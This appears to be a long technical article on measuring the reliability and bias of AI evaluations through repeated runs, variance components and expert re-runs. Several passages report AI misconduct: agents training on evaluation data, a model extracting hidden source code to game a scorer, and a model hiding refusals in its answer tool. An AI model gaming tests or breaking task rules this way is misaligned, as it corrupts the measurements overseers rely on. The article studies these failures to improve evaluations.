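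Bushery and colleagues treat an index below 20% as low, 20–50% as moderate and above 50% as high, which would give the invented evaluation a moderate problem. But the bands come from surveys, and an agent's index can be high even when every record is correct. For an AI evaluation, the index is better read as measuring how little one attempt reveals about a particular task.

A low GDR can be misleading when successes are rare, as they often are in tests of dangerous capabilities. In another invented set of 200 tasks, both runs pass one task, each run passes three that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 193. The GDR is only 3%, but the index is 77%. The runs agree on nearly all the failures, but only one of the seven tasks passed in either run was passed in both. Reporting the 97% agreement rate would make a very unreliable list of dangerous successes look reliable.

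The net difference rate (NDR), which is the first run's success rate minus the second's, gives a check on whether the conditions really matched. In the 200-task table it is $0.30-0.29 = 0.01$. Its standard error depends on the shares of tasks that changed in each direction, $p_{10} = 0.08$ for pass then fail and $p_{01} = 0.07$ for fail then pass:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{10}+p_{01}-(p_{10}-p_{01})^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.0001}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

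A difference of 1 point with a standard error of 2.7 is consistent with matching conditions but isn't strong evidence of them, because the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +6 points. If a change in hardware moved the score by 6 points, as removing the memory limits did for Anthropic, a test on 200 tasks with this much disagreement would detect it only about 60% of the time. Changes that make some tasks easier and others harder can also cancel out in the NDR. The frozen settings are therefore better evidence than a small NDR that the conditions matched.

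### More than two runs

Two runs can show that a task is unstable, but they can't distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 80%. With $m$ runs on each of $n$ tasks, and $\hat p_i$ as the share of runs that succeed on task $i$, the estimator of response variance becomes

$$\widehat{\text{SRV}} = \frac{m}{n(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

Estimating each task's success rate from the same few runs makes the outcomes look less scattered than they are, and the factor $m/(m-1)$ corrects for this. With two runs, a task contributes only if its outcomes differ, and the formula reduces to GDR/2.

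The same runs can show what happens when a system gets several tries. For a task with $c$ successes in $m$ runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use these estimators of at least one success in $k$ attempts (Pass@k) and of success in all $k$ (Pass^k):

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{Pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

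Evaluators estimate the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts by calculating the share of all possible sets of $k$ completed runs that include a success. If an agent finds the flag in 4 of 10 runs, 20 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only failures, so its estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is $1-20/120$, or 83%. Using the observed success rate directly, $1-(1-0.4)^3$, gives 78%. This shortcut is too low on average over many evaluations, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Counting sets of runs gives an unbiased estimate, which evaluators then average over all the tasks.

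In the 200-task table, the system passes at least once on 37% of tasks (Pass@2) and both times on 22% (Pass^2). The 15-point gap equals the GDR because the tasks that count for Pass@2 but not for Pass^2 are the ones on which the runs disagree.

These formulas only work for $k$ up to $m$, which matters if an attacker can make more than $m$ attempts. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time, and the evaluator would then estimate Pass@10 as zero. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who could make 100 of them would almost certainly succeed at least once.

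### How much identical runs differ

A model can give different responses to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable word. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, used greedy decoding to run small open-weight models on a fixed set of harmful requests and matching harmless ones, and had another model judge whether each response was a refusal. They controlled their own machines and software versions. When they repeated the runs, only 12–58% of the responses were identical word for word, and 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to batching. A computer processes several requests together, and the composition of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change one word, which then changes the rest of the response.

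The flips nearly cancelled out in Zhang and colleagues' main measure, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. One passage of their appendix gives the largest change in this gap between repeats as 0.010, while another gives changes of 0.01–0.06 over four to eight repeats per model. The wider range is safer to rely on and is roughly what chance alone would produce. If 4.3% of the verdicts on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests flip independently and in random directions, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

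Agents vary much more, since a small early difference can change everything the agent does next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points, measured from one run of each system, might therefore be due to chance.

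Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the test more repeatable. When DeepSWE-preview, with a simple scaffold, was switched from its recommended temperature to zero, the standard deviation of its scores stayed at 1.0 point and its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. In one pair of runs by another model at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a word or two. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and fixed the fault.

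The published figures also allow a rough calculation of the index of inconsistency. If chance errors are independent across the 500 tasks, the variance between whole runs is the response variance divided by 500. DeepSWE-preview, with the scaffold used in its training, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This implies a response variance of about 0.11 and an index of about 50%. Devstral-2, with the simple scaffold, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies an index of about 26%. Both values are approximate because ten runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, but the measured success rates also suggest that DeepSWE-preview was less consistent. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% every time, compared with 76.2% and 49.1% for Devstral-2.

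An overall score can be stable across runs even when results on individual tasks vary considerably. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on a coding benchmark, in which an overall quality index from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, 15 passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. The formula for $m$ runs gives a response variance between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on how passes and failures were split among those 16, so two runs would disagree on average on about 20–30% of the combinations. An evaluator interested in one dangerous task would learn little from the stability of the overall index.

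Scores can vary widely between runs even when a task gives partial credit. On an expense-claims task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while the Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* takes Doubao's results as a sign of a deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence of this, because a system that did well in one run out of five would still do badly in all three about half the time.

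To see how widely scores vary on one task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score measured how well the result ranked late flights above punctual ones on data the agent never saw. The typical standard deviation among runs of the same pairing, 0.0107, was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages, 0.0095. With three runs per pairing, comparisons of two pairings ranked the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time. When they re-ran the agents' finished code, the scores changed by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents had done.

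Their experiment also shows how a few repeats can miss rare misbehaviour. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file meant for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores. If every pairing broke the rules at the same rate, an evaluator who made three runs would see no violation about 91% of the time. Three matching results are therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in a propensity test, where the rare event is what matters.

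### When several teams run the same test

The international network of government AI safety institutes has held joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model. Differences between their scores are hard to interpret, as with any repeat by another team. One remedy is for each institute to run the full set of tasks at least twice. Suppose that two runs by the same institute disagree on 10% of tasks and two runs by different institutes disagree on 16% (invented figures). The extra 6 points then come from differences in how the institutes ran the test, and those differences would be the first place to look for an unwritten assumption in the protocol. Separating the effects of prompts from those of graders takes a larger experiment.

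The institutes should agree on the protocol in advance but exchange results only after everyone has finished. An institute that sees its score fall below another's has a reason to check its set-up for faults, but it is unlikely to check as hard if the scores match.

### Single runs in November 2026

In November 2026, researchers were still publishing single runs without error bars. Saebo and colleagues ran each of ten models once on the 1,290 phases of their cybersecurity benchmark, citing limited resources. They argue, correctly, that averaging over many tasks reduces the influence of any one random output. But they could also have reported an ordinary standard error from that single run, because the spread of its outcomes reflects both the differences between tasks and the randomness of the model's outputs. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41.4% of the 162 risky requests whose results a program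 could check, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 21.6%. If those requests were independent draws from a larger pool, the standard errors would be about 4 and 3 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many requests concern the same software and the researchers chose them partly for being easy to check. A single run also cannot show how many of Terra's 67 successes would recur if the evaluation were repeated.

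Five of the models refused all 860 requests to demonstrate or exploit a weakness. If those models complied with even 0.35% of such requests on average, a run with no compliance would happen only about 5% of the time, assuming independent attempts. A second run the next day would probably agree with the first and add little. A run a few months later might differ, because the providers' filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of all the refusals recorded for closed models, and those can change at any time.

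## Separating the variance due to tasks, prompts, graders and runs

Two runs scored by the same grader share that grader's mistakes. Suppose one model grader gives a system a success rate of 30%, and a second gives it 38% on the same transcripts. An evaluator who repeats the whole test with only the first grader will get about 30% again and won't discover the 8-point difference. Anything else the evaluator holds fixed, such as the prompt wording or temperature, can hide errors in the same way.

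Messing's simulations illustrate how much this can matter. An ordinary 95% interval from a single configuration contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000. Using several prompts and a statistical model that allowed for differences between them kept coverage at about 52%. Adding several graders raised it to about 84%, and adding several temperatures brought it to the intended 95%. The exact percentages don't carry over to real evaluations, because Messing rescaled the three effects to similar sizes to make each step visible.

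### Crossing tasks with prompts and graders

In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every task with every prompt, grader and temperature, several times each. Messing takes the idea from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural measurements. With $n$ tasks, $v$ prompts, $g$ graders and $m$ repeats at one temperature, the variance of the mean score is

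$$\text{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{T}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{P}}{v}+\frac{\sigma^2_{G}}{g}+\frac{\sigma^2_{TP}}{nv}+\frac{\sigma^2_{TG}}{ng}+\frac{\sigma^2_{PG}}{vg}+\frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{nvgm}$$

The formula divides each component by the number of levels that the score averages over. The components for tasks ($T$), prompts ($P$) and graders ($G$) measure differences in average score, which arise because some tasks are easier, some prompts get more out of the system, and some graders are stricter. The components with two letters are interactions. For example, two graders can pass the same number of tasks and still disagree about which ones should pass, and $\sigma^2_{TG}$ measures that disagreement. The last component, $\sigma^2_R$, is the variance between repeated runs with everything else held fixed.

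Comparing two identical runs estimates only $\sigma^2_R$, which is half the GDR. The spread of scores across tasks combines $\sigma^2_T$ with $\sigma^2_{TP}$ and $\sigma^2_{TG}$. The other three components shift all the tasks' scores together, so a test with one prompt and one grader cannot detect them.

An evaluator who knows the components can use the formula to compare ways of allocating a budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores about 30% on a test with one prompt, and that the components are 0.080 for tasks, 0.001 for graders, 0.060 for the interaction of task and grader, and 0.069 for repeats. They add up to 0.21, the total variance of a single outcome at that success rate. The evaluator has the budget for 400 attempts instead of 100, and one grader scores each attempt.

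| Design | Tasks | Graders | Repeats | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 |
| More repeats | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5.1 |
| More tasks | 400 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| More graders | 100 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |
| More tasks and more graders | 200 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

Repeats help least because they reduce only the last term. More tasks reduce every term except the one for the grader's general strictness, which contributes 3.2 points on its own. If the evaluator only wants to know what score this grader would give, that term drops out, and 400 tasks with one grader give a standard error of 2.3 points. Whether to add tasks or graders therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim as well as on the variance components.

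The best option also depends on price. An agent's attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars, while having another model grade the saved transcript usually costs far less. Suppose that 0.050 of the 0.069 comes from the system's own variation between attempts and 0.019 from noise in the grading. Having four graders score the original 100 attempts then gives a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 5.1 points for making four times as many attempts with a single grader. Adding tasks may be the most expensive option in the table, because experts have to write and check them.

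### Fixed and random factors

A factor is random if the evaluator could have drawn other examples of it and wants the conclusion to hold for those too, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the study. Messing treats tasks and paraphrases of a prompt as random, and temperature and the choice of grader as fixed. A temperature of 0.7 isn't a draw from a population of temperatures, and results at 0 and 0.7 may not predict results at 1.2. Averaging reduces the error from a random factor, but for a fixed factor the evaluator should report how the score changes from one level to the next. Because Messing treats the choice of grader as fixed, Messing's version of the formula omits the term for the graders' general strictness but keeps the interactions with graders.

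Graders could reasonably go in either group. "GPT-4o judged 94% of the responses safe" treats the grader as fixed, while "94% of the responses were safe" seems to imply that another competent grader would reach much the same result. The invented allocation above used the second reading. But evaluators rarely use more than a few graders, and three graders provide very little information about how much graders in general differ. If graders' strictness follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its standard deviation with three graders runs from about half the observed value to six times it.

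Sometimes the average over graders isn't worth estimating. In one of Messing's tests, three models compared pairs of political responses. Depending on the configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first response 5–15% of the time, GPT-4o 22–34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55–71%. Their average was 34%, but no single grader's rate was reliably close to it. Messing left this test out of his comparison of confidence intervals because a wider interval would not have fixed the problem, which was how the graders scored the pairs.

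### A pilot, then a prediction

Evaluators can plan a crossed design by running a small pilot to estimate the variance components, then using the formula to predict the standard error of each design they are considering. Messing's cheapest pilot uses 30 items, two prompts and three repeats, for a total of 180 calls, and costs less than a dollar. It can identify the largest variance component among the factors it varies. For usable estimates, he recommends at least three prompts and five repeats. A pilot also needs at least two graders to detect disagreement between them.

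He tested the approach on the political responses, using a pilot of 4,050 calls to predict the variance of a study with 54,000. The prediction was within 5.8% when the graders compared pairs of responses, but 25.5% too low when they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In both cases the pilot correctly identified the largest component of the variance. However, the pilot was a subset of the full study's data, so a fresh pilot might do worse.

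Variance estimates from a pilot on one model also transfer poorly to another. In Messing's simulations, using a frontier model's estimates for a cheaper, noisier model gave errors of 55–59%, and the reverse gave errors of 127–154%. The recommendation about what to add first was still correct about nine times in ten. Rare outcomes are another problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. If a system can do only 2% of the tasks in a large pool, a random pilot of 30 tasks will include none of them about 55% of the time. Graders would then appear to agree perfectly because the pilot contained no successes for them to disagree about.

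### A crossed study of safety grading

Messing's safety study used AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, one of his two listed affiliations. He took 36 of its prompts, three from each of 12 kinds of hazard such as hate speech and self-harm, and gave them to Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After dropping three refusals, he had 141 responses. Three graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the grading prompt and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 grading calls cost about $12.

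The interaction of item and grader accounted for 43.9% of the variance. The graders called similar numbers of responses safe but disagreed about which ones. Noise between repeats contributed about 28% and differences between the responses about 18%, while prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. With any one grader left out, the interaction still accounted for between 33% and 45% of the variance, so no single grader was responsible for it.

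According to the formula, doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the overall safe rate by 38.7%, while five more repeats would cut it by less than 0.1%. Using one grader instead of three would increase the variance by 106%. Compared with grading each response once, using three prompts and three graders without repeats would reduce the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The full set of prompts, graders and repeats would reduce the standard error by only another 3% for 120 times the cost.

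Messing then tested the confidence intervals an evaluator would report after using only one configuration. The five prompts, three graders and three temperatures make 45 configurations, and for each he calculated an ordinary 95% interval and a corrected one based on the variance components. The ordinary intervals contained the average over all configurations 80% of the time, and the corrected ones 93%. The ordinary intervals missed this often even though they allowed for drawing different responses and every configuration used the same 141. For the ratings of political responses, the ordinary intervals contained the average only 49% of the time, and the corrected ones 93%.

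Only the grading was repeated eight times. Each of the four models answered each prompt once, so the study does not measure how much their behaviour varies between attempts. Messing's framework treats the system under test and the grader separately. For the system under test, he used 200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which need no model grader. Differences between questions accounted for 43% of the variance. Another 21% came from different questions being hard for different models, 20% from variation between repeats, and less than 1% from one prompt being better than another overall. The share from repeats could be much larger for agents, whose attempts can diverge after a few words.

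The 44% is also fragile. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and Messing puts the disputed cases at 6%, or roughly eight of the 141 responses. In a follow-up on 24 of the items, the share was 23.8% for the same three graders, 28.3% for three open-weight graders, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that graders don't disagree merely because some are weak. That may be right, but the 24 items might include only one or two disputed ones.

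The choice of statistical model adds to the uncertainty. Messing fitted a linear model to a yes-or-no outcome because the planning formula requires it. When he used a logistic model instead, the interaction's share of the variance rose from 44% to 87%. Logistic models work with log-odds, and on that scale the difference between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of a "safe" verdict is large, though it is tiny as a probability. Messing says the components rank the same under both models, but his figures show noise between repeats falling from second place to fourth. The shares would change again on a benchmark where half the responses were unsafe, and his simulations didn't test the planning formula at rates above 90%. The study gives evaluators a reason to include graders in the pilot, but not to assume that the 44% applies to another test.

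Prompt wording may matter more than the study suggests, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases. Messing calls the estimate a lower bound and cites earlier work in which changes in formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

Disagreement between graders can still show where errors are likely. Messing compared the verdicts of 45 grading configurations with the majority vote of nine people on 50 responses to questions about state institutions. The configurations matched that vote every time on the third of responses where they disagreed least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they disagreed most. Averaging over graders and temperatures gave 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for a typical single configuration, but averaging doesn't correct an error that all the graders share. The best configuration reached 84%, though an evaluator couldn't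 have identified it without the human votes.

### Hierarchical models and clustered standard errors

Government evaluators have been moving towards hierarchical models, which estimate variance components and the score together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach developed at the AI Security Institute, whose software of the same name applies it to logs from Inspect. The model expresses the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, such as those of the domain, the task and the system. It uses partial pooling, which assumes that the effects at each level come from a common distribution, so estimates for categories with few results also draw on data from the others.

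Partial pooling is useful when agent runs are expensive and a category may have fewer than 20 results, but it can hide the result a safety evaluator is looking for. Suppose a system succeeds on 5% of tasks overall but on 4 of 5 in one category, and the statistical model gives the overall rate as much weight as five tasks. Its estimate for that category is then 42.5% instead of 80%. The lower number may be a better guess on average, since small samples produce many extreme rates by chance, but evaluators should still report the four successes separately.

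Luettgau and colleagues' case for the approach is strongest on thresholds. If a developer treats a score of 25% as a cause for concern, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should be treated much the same, but the developer can't tell from a single number how to handle them. A Bayesian model gives the probability that the true rate is above 25%, and the developer can decide in advance the highest probability it will accept.

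Their rule for showing that two models perform equally well is less convincing. They call performance equivalent if the narrower of the two models' 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. Under this rule, an imprecise measurement makes equivalence easier to show. An interval from 20% to 80%, based on a handful of tasks, would contain an interval from 45% to 55% whether or not the models were similar. An evaluator who wants to show that a re-run matches the original should instead choose the largest acceptable difference beforehand and check that the whole interval for the difference stays within that limit.

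The AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the same kind of statistical model to graders. AISI notes that AI graders tend to favour longer outputs and outputs from their own model family. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) includes properties of the grader and the response in the statistical model that estimates the main result. If people and AI graders have both scored the responses, an interaction term between the grader and the AI model that wrote the response shows how much more an AI grader favours outputs from its own family than people do.

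NIST recommends a closely related method, generalized linear mixed models, and tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the method gave about the same estimates as simple averages but with narrower intervals, though it requires more assumptions about the data. It also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, which could mean that different questions are hard for people and for models or that some labels are wrong.

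Clustered standard errors are a simpler alternative. They account for related tasks tending to succeed or fail together by adding up the errors within each group before squaring them. In an invented example, 200 tasks come from 20 programs with ten tasks each, outcomes within a program have a correlation of 0.2, and the score is 30%. Treating the tasks as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points, but allowing for the clusters raises it to 5.4. The method assumes less about the distribution of the scores than a hierarchical model does, but it needs many clusters. It also estimates only the total uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether adding tasks or adding graders would reduce it more. Neither method can estimate the effect of a grader or prompt that never changed.

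### Reporting the best of several configurations

Variation between configurations also gives developers something to exploit. If a developer tries $K$ configurations that are equally good on average and reports only the highest score, the expected score is

$$E[\text{reported score}] = \mu + \sigma_c\,E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between configurations and each $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten configurations. In Messing's simulation, choosing the best of ten added 0.26 points on the scale from 1 to 5. With the variances from the safety study, the gain was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over three graders and five prompts would reduce the gain on the five-point scale by 46%, whereas using eight prompts with a single grader would reduce it by only 12%.

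Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and published only the best score. Messing estimates that choosing from 27 variants inflates the best score roughly 40% more than choosing from ten, but the standard formula gives about 30%. Some of the winning variant's lead may also have been real, since the variants were different models.

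In tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer the lowest score, because crossing a threshold can mean a delay or costly protections. Suppose that a system's average success rate is 22%, the threshold is 20%, and scores vary across configurations with a standard deviation of 3 points (invented figures). The lowest of ten scores would then average 17.4%, which is below the threshold. A developer could end up reporting a low score without intending to deceive anyone, by investigating every surprisingly high score for a fault in the grader and accepting every low one. A developer may also prefer the highest score, for example when it wants to advertise its model's skill at finding security flaws.

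Trying many configurations is legitimate when the aim is to measure a system's best performance. The evaluator should then rerun the highest-scoring configuration, preferably on new tasks, and report the second score, because any luck in the first score won't carry over. For a claim about typical performance, the evaluator should name the configuration in advance or publish the results for every configuration tried.

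## Expert re-runs and the estimation of bias

Averaging over prompts, graders and repeats doesn't remove an error they all share, such as a faulty scaffold or an impossible task. To find this kind of error, the evaluator has to measure again with a better method. An expert re-run does this for a sample of the tasks. The evaluator treats the experts' outcomes as correct and estimates the bias of the ordinary procedure from the differences between its outcomes and theirs.

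### Sampling, repeating and reconciling

The model's weights stay the same, but everything around them may improve. The steps are as follows.

1. Write down the preferred procedure before looking at any results, including the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and what counts as a success.
2. Draw tasks at random from the full evaluation, including tasks that the system passed.
3. Have experts repair any faults in those tasks and run the system again, without seeing the first outcomes.
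4. Record the experts' outcome for every task before anyone compares it with the original.
5. Where the outcomes disagree, read both transcripts and decide which outcome is right. The reader should preferably not know which run produced which transcript.
6. Code the cause of each disagreement.
7. Read a random sample of the tasks on which the runs agree, since both could be wrong.

OpenAI followed a similar order when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, forming a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before using AI agents' analysis (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

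The codes in the table below cover the usual causes of disagreement. The counts are invented and describe 40 disagreements in a sample of 200 tasks, so each task is worth half a percentage point of the score.

| Cause | Original fail, expert pass | Original pass, expert fail | Effect on the original score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 12 | 0 | −6.0 |
| Tool failure | 7 | 0 | −3.5 |
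| Broken task | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Refusal | 4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Grader error | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Exploited scorer | 0 | 3 | +1.5 |
| No fault found | 3 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | −14.0 |

The grader's five mistakes nearly cancelled out, so they changed the score by only half a point. An evaluator who wants a less biased score should start with the scaffold and the tools. The last cause is necessary because two correct records can differ by chance and some transcripts don't contain enough evidence. Morton and colleagues could not explain 15 of the 306 discrepancies they coded in their school survey.

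Their codes also show that the overall shares can hide differences between questions. Misunderstood questions accounted for about 72% of all discrepancies. But on the question about required hours of physical education, where only 35% of the answers matched, most discrepancies seemed to be interviewers' typing errors. Better wording would have done little to prevent these errors, so Morton and colleagues recommended more training for the interviewers.

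In an AI evaluation, it is often hardest to tell a broken task from an agent's own mistake. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives its auditors a rule for this. The agent can't see the tests, so it must be able to find everything it needs in the prompt, the files or standard knowledge of the field. The agent is at fault if it forgets a stated requirement or runs out of time because of an inefficient strategy. If the tests demand something that the agent could only guess, the task is at fault, even if the agent's solution was also wrong for other reasons. Finding that a task is broken therefore doesn't turn a recorded failure into a success. Someone has to repair the task and run the system again, or drop the task from both runs and accept a slightly different estimand.

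Refusals can be hard to spot without reading transcripts. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec of the AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from safety tests. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), one model had refused roughly 30% of the tasks by entering its refusal in the tool meant for answers. A grader that only compares answers would count those refusals as failed attempts. If such a model scored 35% overall and would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on those it attempted, its capability score should have been 50%.

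### The net difference rate as an estimate of bias

The 40 disagreements above come from this invented table.

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: pass | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Original: fail | 34 | 106 | 140 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

The net difference rate (NDR) is the original success rate minus the experts' success rate, or $0.30-0.44=-0.14$. When a re-run repeats the original conditions, a large NDR is a warning, but here the conditions differ on purpose. Biemer and Woltman explain that if the second measurement gives the true value, the NDR is an unbiased estimate of the bias in the first.

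The standard error comes from the same formula as for two identical runs. With $p_{10}=6/200=0.03$ and $p_{01}=34/200=0.17$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03+0.17-(0.03-0.17)^2}{200}}\approx 0.030$$

The 95% interval for the bias runs from about −20 to −8 points, so the original evaluation clearly underestimated what the system can do, though the exact amount is uncertain.

The same table gives the two error rates. The original run failed 34 of the 88 tasks that the experts passed, so the false negative rate $\theta$ is about 0.39. It passed 6 of the 112 that the experts failed, so the false positive rate $\phi$ is about 0.05. The gross difference rate is 20%, but half of it no longer estimates the response variance, because some of the disagreements are systematic. Salvucci and colleagues treat the full rate as an upper bound on that variance if the second outcomes are free of error.

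An evaluator should be careful with $\theta$ and $\phi$ when the experts make new attempts instead of regrading the old ones. If the system solves each task exactly half the time, two attempts will disagree on half the tasks, and the table will show both error rates as about 0.5 even if every record is correct. The NDR doesn't have this problem, because chance differences in both directions average out.

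Regrading the original transcripts removes most of the ambiguity and costs little once the experts are at work. In the invented example, correcting the five grader errors and the three exploited scorers changes the score from 30% to 29%. The better runs then raise it from 29% to 44%. So the grading made the score 1 point too high, and everything else made it 15 points too low. (How far better elicitation alone can raise a score is an empirical matter with its own literature.)

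### Correcting a full run

Experts can seldom repeat a whole evaluation, but they can correct it from a sample. Suppose that the 200 tasks are a random subsample of 1,000, and that the ordinary procedure gave 31% on the full 1,000. With $o_i$ as the original outcome on task $i$, $e_i$ as the experts' outcome and $s$ as the subsample, the difference estimator is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}o_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(e_i-o_i)=0.31-(-0.14)=0.45$$

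The second term is the NDR with its sign reversed. For these particular 1,000 tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\frac{0.1804}{n}}=\sqrt{0.8\times\frac{0.1804}{200}}\approx 0.027$$

where 0.1804 is the variance of the difference between the two outcomes on a task. The corrected 95% interval is about 40–50%. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected score would be 28–34%, which is narrower and very probably wrong.

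The experts' 200 outcomes alone would give an estimate of 44% with a standard error of 3.1 points. Adding the original outcomes from the other 800 tasks improves the precision about as much as having the experts repeat 55 more tasks. This modest gain depends on the two procedures agreeing reasonably often. If the original outcomes were almost unrelated to the experts', adding them would make the estimate worse.

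Machine-learning researchers use the same calculation under the name of prediction-powered inference. There the cheap outcomes are a model's predictions for a large set of items, and the expensive ones are human labels for a few. Later versions give the cheap outcomes a weight, which survey statisticians know as a regression estimator:

$$\hat\pi_\lambda=\bar e_s+\lambda(\bar o_N-\bar o_s),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{Cov}(e,o)}{\text{Var}(o)}$$

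Here $\bar e_s$ and $\bar o_s$ are the expert and original success rates in the subsample, and $\bar o_N$ is the original rate on the full set. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the difference estimator, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the original run. In the example $\lambda$ is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 44.7% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the original results predict the expert results poorly, $\lambda$ is small, so in large samples the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert re-runs alone.

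None of this justifies applying the correction to another system. If a stronger model could really do 80% of the tasks and $\theta$ and $\phi$ stayed the same, the bias formula implies that the ordinary procedure would understate its score by about 30 points, rather than 14. The error rates may change too, for instance if a stronger model finds more solutions that the grader doesn't expect.

### Three answers from one set of runs

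When a model exploits the scorer, reading the transcript more carefully doesn't settle the result, because the evaluator still has to decide what outcome should replace the recorded one. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

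| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first treatment is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The third credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which helps explain the very wide interval.

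An expert re-run could do better by closing each exploit and letting the model try again, so that every task has a result obtained without cheating. The wording of the prompt would matter, since METR believes prompts and task instructions also influence how often a model cheats. Such a re-run would take considerable resources, and a model that cheats this readily might find another exploit. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

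### Auditing only the failures

Evaluators often audit the results that look wrong, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of bias. Suppose that experts examine only the 140 original failures in the invented table of 200 tasks. They find 34 that should be passes, which raises the score from 30% to 47%, and conclude that the original score was 17 points too low. Experts who examine only the 60 passes find six that should be failures, which lowers the score to 27%, and conclude that the original was 3 points too high. Both groups judge every task they examine correctly, but making both sets of corrections gives a score of 44%, so the original was 14 points too low.

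Checking only surprising results also biases the score, in a direction that depends on what the auditor expected. A team that expected a weak model will scrutinise the successes and lower the score. A search for cheating is also one-sided unless someone looks just as hard for wrongly recorded failures.

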